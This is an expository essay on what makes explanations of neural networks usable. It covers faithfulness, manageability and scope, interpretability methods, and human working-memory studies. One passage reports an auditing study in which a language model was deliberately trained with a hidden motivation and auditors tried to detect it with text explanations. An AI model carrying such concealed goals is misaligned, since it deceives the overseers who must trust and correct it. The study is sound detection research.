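# Criteria for judging whether people can use explanations of neural networks

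## What is an explanation of a neural network, and what does using one involve?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. A training procedure adjusts the numbers over many examples until the program's outputs are good enough for its purpose. Because nobody chooses the numbers individually, even the people who built a network usually cannot say how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability research tries to produce explanations. An explanation is any account of why a network behaves as it does, such as a list of rules, an input with the important words highlighted, a diagram of internal parts, or a paragraph of text.

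People want explanations in order to use them. A doctor may want to know why a program flagged a scan before acting on it, and an engineer may want to know what causes a recurring mistake. An explanation can be accurate and still help neither of them, and the most accurate explanation possible is the clearest example.

### The complete account

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. An activation is a number that the network computes while it processes a particular input, so activations differ from input to input. A unit inside the network multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. If the incoming numbers are 0.5 and 2.0 and the weights are 1.2 and −0.1, the sum is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The unit's activation is that sum, usually after one more step such as replacing negative values with zero, and later units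 take it as their input.

A complete description of a neural network may not help anyone understand it. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, wrote that a network's weights and architecture (the plan of which unit feeds which) together "fully specify its behavior over all possible input distributions". But if a small network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative had 50,000 weights, someone reading them aloud at one per second would need almost fourteen hours, and still wouldn't know whether the network can handle sarcasm. Writing out every multiplication for a single review would be similarly long and uninformative. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles perfectly and can move each atom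 at will. Such a physicist might still not understand the system those particles make up.

The complete account of a network, its weights, is therefore close to useless to a person, though a machine can now make some use of it. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and no tools. Astra named the game, Breakout, with a stated confidence of 99%. The next day, Goedecke objected in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) that the network's inputs carried labels such as "agent" and "moving objects" for each cell of the game's grid. Three lines of code turn the first layer of weights into a heatmap, and Goedecke thinks a person could recognise several of the games from the heatmaps alone. That may well be right, but the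 person would be reading the heatmap, a new and much smaller explanation computed from the weights.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra 1,461 problems about small networks and let it write its own analysis programs. Astra solved 83% of the problems, including all 448 in which the weights alone determine the answer. Of the 243 failures, 228 depended on how a network behaves with real data that Astra did not have. These failures partly reflect a limit of the weights as an explanation, whoever reads them. The film network's weights determine its output for any string of words, but they don't show which reviews people will write.

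### One network, five explanations

Suppose the film network scores the review "Two hours long and not boring for a minute" at 0.91, where anything above 0.5 counts as positive. A researcher could explain this score in several ways.

The quickest way to explain an output is to highlight the words that mattered most. Methods that do this are called input attribution. One common version shades each part of the input according to how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. In the example, "not" and "boring" come out darkest. A reader learns where to look, but may be puzzled that "boring" matters so much to a positive verdict, because the shading does not show how the network combines the two words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as the general limit of such methods.

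A rule list describes the behaviour from outside. The researcher feeds the network many reviews and looks for a short set of rules that gives the same answers:

1. If a negating word comes at most two words before a word of criticism, answer "positive".
2. Otherwise, if the review contains a word of criticism, answer "negative".
3. Otherwise, answer "positive".

Suppose these rules match the network on 94 of 100 test reviews. One of the mismatches is "Not only boring but endless", which the network correctly marks as negative and the rules mark as positive.

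The remaining forms come from inside the network. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers treat as one unit and often label with a word or phrase. Single units of the network often respond to several unrelated things. In the film network, one unit might be active both for "not boring" and for any mention of a running time. Researchers therefore look for features as directions in activation space, which are particular mixtures of many units' activations.

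A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. If $h$ is the list of activations at some point in the network, the autoencoder turns it into a list of feature strengths $z$ and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from $z$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

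The left term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The right term penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features. For a layer of 100 units, the dictionary might hold 800 features, with about five active on a given review.

A person or a language model has to label each feature that the autoencoder finds, by looking at the inputs on which the feature is most active. If those inputs contain "not boring", "never drags" and "hardly a waste", for example, the label might be "denied criticism". The label is a guess from examples, so it can fit new reviews well and still fail a causal test, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. It fails if changing the feature does not change the output in the way that the label implies.

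A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour. Here one part responds to negating words and another to words of criticism; both feed the feature "denied criticism", which raises the score. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one particular input. The graph is usually much larger than researchers want at first, so they prune it by removing the parts that contribute least to the output. Tracing the film review might turn up 60 features, of which perhaps four remain after pruning. One of the 56 discarded features may respond to "not only". It does nothing on this review, but the correct answer on "Not only boring but endless" depends on it.

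Finally, an explanation can be a written sentence, such as "The network counts criticism as praise when a negating word comes before it." A person can write this sentence after studying the circuit, or a model can generate text directly from the activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a method for Claude, the company's language model. One copy of the model turns an activation into English text, another copy reconstructs the activation from that text alone, and training rewards text that makes the reconstruction accurate.

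### One output or the whole model

An explanation of an individual prediction is usually called local, and an explanation of the model's overall behaviour is called global (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). The highlighted words are a local explanation because they concern a single review, while the rule list is intended to be a global one.

Circuits can be either kind of explanation, which causes confusion. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that looks for the parts behind a capability, and checks them against a whole dataset of inputs, from work that traces how features interact on one query. The four-feature graph of the film review is the second kind of work, and it may explain well why this review got 0.91. The written sentence sounds like a summary of that graph, but it covers every review that contains a negating word. "Not only boring but endless" shows that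 this is too broad, which a reader couldn't tell from the sentence alone.

### Is it true, can a person follow it, does it help?

People often conflate three questions when they ask whether an explanation is good. One is whether it is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the computation the network performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a weaker sense of faithfulness, in which the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from a stronger one, in which its intermediate steps also match the model's. The film rules match the model's outputs fairly well, but 94 matching answers cannot establish whether the network does anything resembling "look two words back".

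Whether a person can follow the explanation is a separate question, as the weight file shows. The answer depends only partly on length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who think of good explanations as a kind of compression, note that a zip file is shorter than the original document but not obviously easier to understand.

An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps with a task. "The network answers 'positive' when its score is above 0.5" is true and easy to follow, but it doesn't help an engineer find out why the network misjudges sarcastic reviews.

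Readers who confuse readability with truth can mistake a fluent explanation for a correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to a human reader and faithful if it reflects the model's internal reasoning. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies this distinction to court documents. For the film network, "The network judges the reviewer's overall tone" is a plausible explanation, but it is wrong if the circuit description is correct.

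Whether an explanation is true is harder to separate from whether it helps, because a true explanation ought to help with something. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if someone who has it can better predict what the model will do with similar inputs. To test this, an observer sees a model's answer to a question, with or without the model's explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. If the explanation improves the predictions, it counts as faithful. The advantage of this definition is that anyone can measure faithfulness. But a correct explanation that is too long for the observer would fail the test, and the film rules, which may have nothing to do with the network's inner steps, would probably pass it. The test measures usefulness for prediction, which is evidence about truth but not the same thing.

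Anyone who reads English can read Anthropic's text explanations, but they are sometimes false and may help with only some tasks. One explanation attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Anthropic therefore advises reading them for recurring themes and checking the findings by other means. In one test, the explanations helped an auditor identify a hidden motivation that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model, which caused dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate into every recipe. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools available. This is a large relative gain, but the auditor still failed most of the time. The gain also may not carry over to other tasks. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which tools that read activations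 gave AI agents no advantage over reading transcripts alone when predicting what a model would do in altered situations.

### What "interpretability" names

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed papers that called their models interpretable and found that few of them defined the word. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined, and the second seemed more likely from the literature.

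The papers also gave different reasons for wanting interpretability. Some researchers wanted grounds for trusting a model, some wanted hypotheses about cause and effect, and others wanted to check decisions for discrimination or to know whether a model would still work in new conditions. Lipton illustrates this last concern with a model of pneumonia risk that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients did die less often in the data, because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

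Lipton also found several meanings in what the papers offered. Some meant transparency, an understanding of how the model works, which itself divides into three:

- Simulatability, in Lipton's sense, requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Researchers now also use the word for a person's ability to predict the model's output from an explanation.
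- Decomposability requires that each part of the model makes sense by itself.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably arrives at a single solution.

In other papers, "explanation" meant post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model. This information can take the form of text, highlighted parts of the input, or similar past cases, and it need not show how the model works.

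A model can satisfy one of these and fail another. Suppose the film network were replaced with a linear model that gives each of 30,000 words a weight, such as +1.8 for "superb" and −1.5 for "boring", and adds up the weights of the words in a review. Each weight makes sense by itself, but nobody can take in all 30,000 at once, though a person could easily add up the forty that apply to one short review. Similarly, Lipton notes that a decision tree can be enormous while the path from the top to any one answer stays short. Even the meaning of a single weight depends on what else the model includes. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. The weight for "boring" would also shift if the model gained a separate entry for "not boring". Lipton concluded that linear models, rule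 lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a long enough rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

The loose definition of interpretability matters most for post-hoc explanations, because it is tempting to judge them by asking readers which ones they like. Lipton warned that a developer who optimises explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading. A later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that work on text explanations had so far "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanation they preferred. Lipton proposed that anyone claiming interpretability should state which definition they are using. Anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should also say what it is for and give evidence that it serves that purpose.

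## Which properties make an explanation usable?

Lipton complained that few papers defined interpretability. Researchers have since published many lists of the properties that a good explanation should have. The lists are long and use conflicting vocabulary, but most of the entries concern one of three things:

- Manageability is how far a person can read an explanation, hold it in mind and work through it in the time available.
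- Reliability is how far an explanation is true of the network, and stays the same when someone repeats the analysis or changes it slightly. Faithfulness is one part of it.
- Scope is the range of inputs and behaviours for which the explanation holds.

*From Approximation to Emergence* gives the shortest list, requiring an explanation to be faithful to the model's computation, legible enough for people to inspect, and broad enough to transfer across examples. Meeting only two of these criteria is not enough. A set of features can look clear and meaningful but play no part in producing the behaviour. A faithful circuit can be too large to understand, and a circuit that works on one part of a benchmark can fail elsewhere.

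Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* describes nearly the same three properties for a different kind of explanation, a simple model that imitates a complicated one on some of its inputs. The builder of the simple model has to trade off how faithful it is to the original, how easy it is to understand, and how wide a range of inputs it is valid for.

### Three explanations of a loan network

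An example shows that the three criteria are independent. Suppose a bank's network reads twelve yes/no answers on a loan application. It approves the application if the applicant pays payroll tax and has no unpaid debt. The other ten answers, including the answer to "Do you earn a salary?", have no effect. But in every application so far, the salary answer has matched the payroll tax answer.

1. **The printout.** This lists all 4,096 possible combinations of answers, with every multiplication that the network performs and the verdict. It is true and covers everything. But at one row per second it would take 68 minutes to read the verdicts alone, and the reader might still not notice that ten of the answers make no difference.
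2. **The salary explanation.** "The network approves applicants who have a salary and no unpaid debt." This is short and gives the right verdict for every application the bank has received, but it is false. If the bank stopped asking about salaries in order to help the self-employed, the network's decisions would stay exactly the same.
3. **The debt explanation.** "The network rejects everyone with unpaid debt." This is short and true. If one applicant in seven has unpaid debt, though, it leaves out the other six.

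So each criterion can fail while the other two hold. An explanation can also satisfy all three, as "The network approves applicants who pay payroll tax and have no unpaid debt" does.

The salary explanation is hard to classify. It counts as faithful in the weaker sense, which requires only that the outputs match. But it gives the wrong verdict for an applicant who earns a salary abroad and pays no payroll tax, which looks like a problem of scope. Distinguishing a failure of faithfulness from a failure of scope requires examining how the network computes its answer or trying inputs that the bank has not seen yet.

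### Sorting the published lists

The published criteria can't be reliably sorted by name, because researchers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found when they surveyed the formulas in use for *What Makes a Good Explanation?*. For example, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, use "consistency" to mean that identical inputs get identical explanations. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, it means that an explanation contains no logical contradiction. Mittelstadt uses it for how well an approximation performs across different models that learned the same task from the same data.

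Nauta and colleagues drew twelve properties from the conceptual literature and called them the Co-12 because each name starts with "Co". Seven fit the three groups. Correctness is "nothing but the truth" and completeness is "the whole truth". Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations, and covariate complexity is about whether the explanation uses concepts that people understand. Completeness fits the groups least neatly, because it covers both how much of the model's inner workings an explanation describes and how well it reproduces the model's outputs.

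*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. People rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. One story of a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, contains over 20 events and 30 causes, of which people select a few. They also tend to prefer explanations that cite fewer causes and account for more events. In one experiment, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, and they preferred pregnancy as the explanation to a combination of too little exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus.

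Ayonrinde and Jaburi took their list of properties from the philosophy of science. They ask which of two competing explanations to prefer, and they call a property a virtue if it indicates that an explanation is true. Accuracy, for instance, is how well an explanation fits the data it was made for, and fruitfulness is how well it fits data that came later. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists only four properties: soundness, simplicity, generality and relevance.

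| List | Manageability | Reliability | Scope | Hard to place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Approximation to Emergence* | legible | faithful | broad | |
| Nauta and colleagues | compactness, composition, covariate complexity | correctness, consistency, continuity | completeness | contrastivity, confidence, context, coherence, controllability |
| Miller | selection of a few causes, simplicity | truth | generality | contrast, coherence, conversation, causes rather than probabilities |
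| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | simplicity | accuracy, descriptiveness, consistency, causal mechanism | fruitfulness, unification, co-explanation | falsifiability, precision, power, prior probability, hard-to-varyness, lawfulness |
| *Trustworthy Machine Learning* | simplicity | soundness | generality | relevance |

The placement of simplicity is questionable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value simplicity because they think simple explanations are more likely to be true, and they measure it by the number of entities, the number of bits in the description, or the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. These measures don't establish that a person can follow the explanation.

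### Criteria that do not fit

Several of the remaining criteria concern the reader's question. According to Miller, people ask why one event happened instead of another. Oxygen in the atmosphere was a cause of the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but "faulty seals" is a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch. A contrast also makes an explanation more manageable by reducing the number of causes worth mentioning. Relevance and context still belong in a separate group, because an explanation can be short, true and broad without answering the reader's question.

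Coherence is agreement with what the reader already believes, and it can work against reliability. Anyone who expects banks to care about salaries will find the salary explanation coherent. Researchers often measure coherence. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence that the explanations were good, and 22% tested them with people. Among the papers that measured something, most measured one or two of the twelve properties, and coherence was one of the two measured most often.

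Falsifiability and precision concern how easily evidence could count against an explanation. They are needed to find out whether an explanation is reliable, but an explanation can be precise, testable and wrong. "Hard-to-varyness" combines two groups. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if no small edit improves

$$hv(E)=\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E),$$

where the first term measures how well $E$ fits the data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. In the loan example, changing "have a salary" to "pay payroll tax" leaves the fit to past applications the same and hardly changes the complexity. The formula therefore gives the bank almost no reason to prefer the true explanation to the false one until it has applications in which the two answers differ.

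Lawfulness, or "nomologicity", means that an explanation appeals to general principles about neural networks. It resembles scope, except that it covers many networks, while scope here concerns the behaviour of one. Conversation and controllability are properties of the process of getting an explanation, such as whether a person can ask a follow-up question.

### Why the criteria conflict

An explanation of the loan network can satisfy all three criteria because the network is so simple. Suppose the bank retrains it, and the new network follows the same rule with thirty exceptions, each of which reverses the verdict for a different 1% of applicants. A full explanation now takes 31 lines. If the reader has time for only six, the author can present the rule and five exceptions as if they held for everyone, and be wrong about 25% of applicants. Alternatively, the author can say that the six lines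 hold for only 75% of applicants. But then the reader has to know which applicants those are, and unless the missing exceptions have something obvious in common, describing them takes another 25 lines.

Compact proofs make part of this conflict measurable. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the method, researchers turn an explanation into a formal proof that the model's accuracy is at least some number. They want that number to be as close as possible to the real accuracy and the proof to need as little computation as possible. Running the original loan network on all 4,096 combinations gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. If researchers first prove that ten answers have no effect, they need to check only four combinations. If those ten answers had small effects, however, researchers would have to either track them, which lengthens the proof, or assume the worst about them,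 which weakens the guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

Researchers face the same conflict when they decide which parts to include in a circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a minimal explanation may leave out parts that matter only on rare inputs. For safety, this can be worse than including redundant parts, because an unusual or hostile prompt may activate the omitted pathway.

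People can also prefer a simple explanation to a more likely one. Miller reports experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which participants chose whether one disease or several explained a patient's symptoms. Many chose the single disease even when they could work out from the information provided that the combination was more likely. The preference weakened when Lombrozo gave them the joint probability directly. Asking people which explanation they like best, the practice Lipton warned about, may therefore favor simple explanations over true ones.

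### How the purpose changes the weights

If no explanation of a complicated model can do well on every criterion, it matters which one to give up first. Liao, Zhang and colleagues studied how that choice depends on the explanation's purpose in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (HCOMP 2022). They compiled twelve criteria and six purposes from the literature, recruited 35 experts on explainable AI, and assigned each expert one of five applications: investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. The experts rated each criterion's importance for each purpose from 1 to 5.

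In a second survey, 32 crowd workers with experience of financial investment answered the same questions. The survey covered only the investment application, not model improvement, because most crowd workers have never built a model. The workers first had to pass at least six of twelve training tasks that taught them what the criteria meant.

The criteria closest to reliability, manageability and scope are faithfulness, comprehensibility and completeness. These are the experts' average ratings:

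| Purpose | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model | 4.61 | 3.94 | 3.67 |
| Assessing what the system can do | 4.09 | 4.20 | 3.23 |
| Making a decision with its help | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.11 |
| Adjusting how the system behaves | 4.26 | 3.63 | 3.80 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.20 | 4.14 | 4.00 |
| Auditing the model | 4.54 | 3.49 | 4.37 |

The importance of completeness depends most on the purpose. An auditor needs to cover the whole model, while someone deciding about one case usually doesn't. Ratings for faithfulness vary least and never fall below 4. Comprehensibility matters less when people have time. One expert rated it lower for adjusting a system because the user can "stop and think for a while".

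The differences between purposes were statistically significant (p = 0.038), but those between applications were not. With only about seven experts per application, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The crowd workers did not differ significantly from the experts in how they thought the purpose should change the weights, but they rated personalisation higher overall (3.88 against 3.14).

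Two criteria outside the three groups rated very highly when Liao and colleagues combined both surveys. "Translucence", meaning that an explanation states its own limits, averaged 4.27, just behind faithfulness at 4.31, and communicating the AI's uncertainty averaged 4.20. People apparently want to know the limits of reliability and scope, and few existing methods help them with this. A note that the salary explanation rests only on past applications would have been useful to the bank. Compactness averaged only 3.22, well below comprehensibility at 3.96, which suggests that people don't equate short explanations with clear ones. Actionability, the basis of Orgad and colleagues' criteria, was in the middle at 3.72.

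The study's main weakness is that it collected opinions about imagined situations. Participants didn't audit a model or make an investment using an explanation, so their ratings are evidence of what people think they need. Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to choose simpler tests when researchers can't run the most realistic of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of testing, in which the intended users do the real task.

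### Does usability depend too much on the reader for any list to work?

The variation between purposes suggests a more basic objection, that nobody can say what makes an explanation usable without naming a reader and a task. Some researchers include both in their definition of an explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a representative of some target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. Its example is a smart coffee machine, whose target groups include consumers, maintenance workers and developers. Mittelstadt notes that a complete explanation may be just what a developer needs for debugging but useless to a loan applicant who wants to know which parts of their financial history counted most.

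The objection is right about manageability, which by definition depends on the person and the time they have. It is much weaker for reliability, because the loan network ignores the salary answer no matter who reads the explanation. Mittelstadt observes that philosophers disagree about whether successful communication is a quality of the explanation or of the act of giving it, but that both sides can distinguish it from whether the stated causes are correct. Scope depends partly on the person. The network determines which applicants the debt explanation covers, but whether that is enough depends on the task. It may be all that an applicant with unpaid debt needs, but it is far too little for an auditor.

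The usual reply is that the purpose determines how much each property matters, but researchers can still list the possible properties in advance. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, argues that nobody can meaningfully assess an explanation without stating the required properties and the intended purpose. For example, an auditor might put robustness first, while an engineer debugging a model interactively might care more about how quickly a method runs. This seems a good answer for the three groups, but it doesn't help much with relevance, because no one can check whether an explanation answers the reader's question without knowing the question.

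The reply also leaves open how to combine the criteria. Liao and colleagues propose a weighted sum, which multiplies a method's score on each criterion by that criterion's importance for the purpose and adds up the results. But a high score on one criterion can then make up for a complete failure on another. If only the three criteria in the table are used, weighted by the experts' ratings for decision-making, a salary explanation with full marks for comprehensibility and completeness and zero for faithfulness earns 7.08 of 11.22 possible points, or 63%, although it is false. If meeting any two criteria really is not enough, it would be better to set a minimum for each one according to the task. A customer in a hurry could then accept a lower minimum for faithfulness than an auditor would, without accepting an explanation that is wrong.

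## How much can a person take in?

How manageable an explanation is depends partly on how much its reader can hold at once in working memory, the store people use to follow a long sentence or add up two prices in their head. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller noted that people can repeat back about seven items straight after learning them. Nelson Cowan later put the capacity at about four. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, people manage about seven when they can group the items and draw on long-term memory, and about four when experimenters minimise both kinds of help.

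A chunk is a group of items that someone remembers as one. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of CIAFBINSA, which is nine items to someone who reads it letter by letter but three to someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. How much fits into working memory therefore depends on what the reader already knows. An engineer who has studied the film network for a month can remember "denied criticism" as one item, while a newcomer has to remember a negating word, a word of criticism and the maximum distance between them.

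### Why there is no seven-item limit

Someone reading an explanation can look back at the page, so they only need to keep in mind what the current step requires. The memory experiments tested recall, so they don't imply that an explanation should have at most seven parts, or four. Even an enormous decision tree can be easy to use if the path to each answer is short, as in Lipton's example. A set of rules that all refer to one another can be hard to use even if there are only three.

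Psychologists also disagree about what kind of limit this is. Miller was cautious about the number seven, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* points out, and asked whether its appearance in two different kinds of task was more than a coincidence. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a more recent dispute. On one view, working memory has about four slots, and people forget whatever doesn't fit. On the other, people can store any number of items, but the items share a fixed resource, so each additional one makes the memory of all of them less precise. If the second view is right, readers remember an explanation less precisely as it gets larger, but there is no particular size at which it becomes too large.

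The vagueness may affect some kinds of information more than others. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) asked people to remember word lists of different lengths, then tested them on one word from each list. They made more errors with longer lists, but they nearly always confused the correct word with another from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one went. This suggests that circuits and attribution graphs may be hard to remember, because connections make up most of the explanation. A reader might remember that the film network has features for negating words, criticism and running times, but not which of them raises the score. However, Oberauer did not test people reading diagrams, which stay in view.

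### Rules about aliens

Since memory research doesn't give a limit, researchers have to measure how people cope with explanations of different sizes. The most careful attempt is probably six experiments by Lage and colleagues. They recruited 150 people for each experiment, 900 in total, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The experiments were about aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Three were about the aliens' taste in food, and the other three, which had the same design, were about their medicines.

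Each explanation was a list of rules that supposedly came from a machine learning system, although the researchers had written them by hand. One rule said, in effect, that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding in sunny weather, wants either spices or vegetables with grains. Participants used the rules for three tasks:

- **Simulation:** given some facts about an alien, choose something that the system would recommend.
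- **Verification:** given the facts and a recommendation, say whether the recommendation agrees with the rules.
- **Counterfactual:** say whether the answer changes if one of the facts changes.

The researchers varied one aspect of the rules at a time. For each subject, one experiment varied length, with lists of 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each conclusion. Another added 1, 3 or 5 new concepts to 4 ordinary lines. The last repeated conditions 2 to 5 times in a list of 6 lines.

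Lage and colleagues call a newly defined concept a "cognitive chunk". The term is a little confusing, because a chunk in the psychologists' sense makes remembering easier, while a new concept is one more thing to learn. In an example from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work that tested only verification, "windy" means that the alien is checking the news or coughing. In the concept experiments, half of the explanations defined such names on separate lines, and the other half had the definition written out wherever it was needed.

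The analysis included only people who answered every question correctly in one of two practice rounds. This left 367 of the original 900, or between 52 and 70 per experiment. The filter was meant to remove people who were rushing to get paid, but it must also have removed some who found the rules too hard, so the results describe readers who could already do the task.

The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to reach a correct answer, averaged over the three tasks.

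| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Both effects of concepts were statistically significant for food and for medicine, but the effect of repetition was not significant for either. Extra lines and terms had a significant effect for only one of the two. Lage and colleagues write that it was food, but the p-values in their table are much smaller for medicine, so the text is probably mistaken.

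None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found an explanation difficult could take longer. When the researchers hurried people in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply. Lage and colleagues expect that a time limit would turn the delays into errors. In experiments on house prices, people predicted a model's output less accurately when its explanation was longer.

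The type of question made a larger difference than most changes to the text. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and they got the counterfactual ones wrong more often. So people who can use an explanation to predict one output may not be able to use it to work out what would have changed that output.

### What to shorten first

Going by these figures, removing one new concept saves a reader as much time as removing five or six lines. Designers of rule lists had often worked on keeping the rules from overlapping, which reduces repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers pay more attention to length and to how they introduce concepts.

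The comparison between lines and concepts isn't quite fair, however. A reader can scan a list of rules for the ones that apply and skip the others, but the researchers deliberately made every question require all of the concepts. This may explain part of the difference between one second per extra line and six per extra concept. If so, an extra line that everyone had to use would take longer than a second, and a concept that most readers could ignore would take less than six.

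The result about names is more surprising, because Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. For the film network, it implies that people would work faster with this version:

> If a negating word comes at most two words before a word of criticism, answer "positive".

than with this one:

> "Denied criticism" means that a negating word comes at most two words before a word of criticism. If the review contains denied criticism, answer "positive".

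Lage and colleagues think the reason may be that a reader can find the answer in one long line instead of looking it up in two. But names may not always slow people down. Each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, and if a concept recurred often enough, writing out its definition each time would surely be worse than naming it. Also, a name like "windy" for coughing doesn't help the reader understand the concept, and may even mislead. Lage and colleagues cite a study of logic programs by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people could recognise sometimes made simulation faster. A good label for a feature is more like those concepts than like "windy". It seems reasonable to name a concept if it recurs often or if readers already have a word for it, and otherwise to write it out.

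### Half an hour for 300 nodes?

Suppose an attribution graph has 300 labelled nodes, each a new concept to the reader. At six seconds per concept, the reader would need half an hour to take them all in. That is a long time to spend on one output, but an engineer investigating a serious failure might well accept it.

The half-hour estimate is little more than a guess, and it is too low. It assumes that a straight line fitted to experiments with at most five concepts continues to 300 nodes. Five definitions fit on one screen, and a reader may remember most of them. With 300, people would forget early nodes before they reached the later ones and would have to go back. The links add more work, because 300 nodes can form 44,850 pairs. Any real graph connects only some of these, but Oberauer's results suggest that readers would forget the connections first.

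The estimate is too high in other ways. Many labels in a graph resemble each other, so a reader could treat ten features about Texas as one. Readers may also need only a small part of the graph to answer their question, and an expert would already recognise many of the concepts.

The six-second figure also depends on the definitions being correct. A researcher with a new graph has to decide what the nodes mean and which belong together. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites one to two hours as the time needed to annotate one graph fully by hand.

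### When longer explanations do better

An explanation in plain English can be short and still hard to follow. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) cites the cartoonist Randall Munroe's joke about route directions: take every left turn unless it leads to a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president.

Extra detail can also give people a better picture of how a system works. In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the soundness (which Nauta and colleagues call correctness) and the completeness of a recommendation system's explanations. Completeness mattered more than soundness for the accuracy of users' mental models, their ideas of how the system made its recommendations. People who got more complete explanations also thought that reading them was more worth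 the effort.

This doesn't contradict the alien experiments. Lage and colleagues gave people everything they needed to answer the question, so more material could only slow them down. Kulesza and colleagues asked what people had learned about the system, and people can't learn about parts that the explanation leaves out. But the benefit came from certain types of information, not from length itself, and the Kulesza study was small, qualitative and limited to a single setting.

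Fürnkranz and colleagues studied a different question, whether people find longer rules more believable. Participants compared pairs of rules that covered a similar number of cases. For example, one rule might classify a mushroom as edible by its smell, and the other by its gills, stalk, ring and spore colour. The researchers collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs and measured the correlation between length and plausibility, where 1 would mean that people always favour the longer rule and −1 the shorter.

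People preferred longer rules about mushrooms (0.37) and about the quality of life in cities (0.20). They showed no significant preference between longer and shorter rules about traffic accidents (0.05) or films (−0.01).

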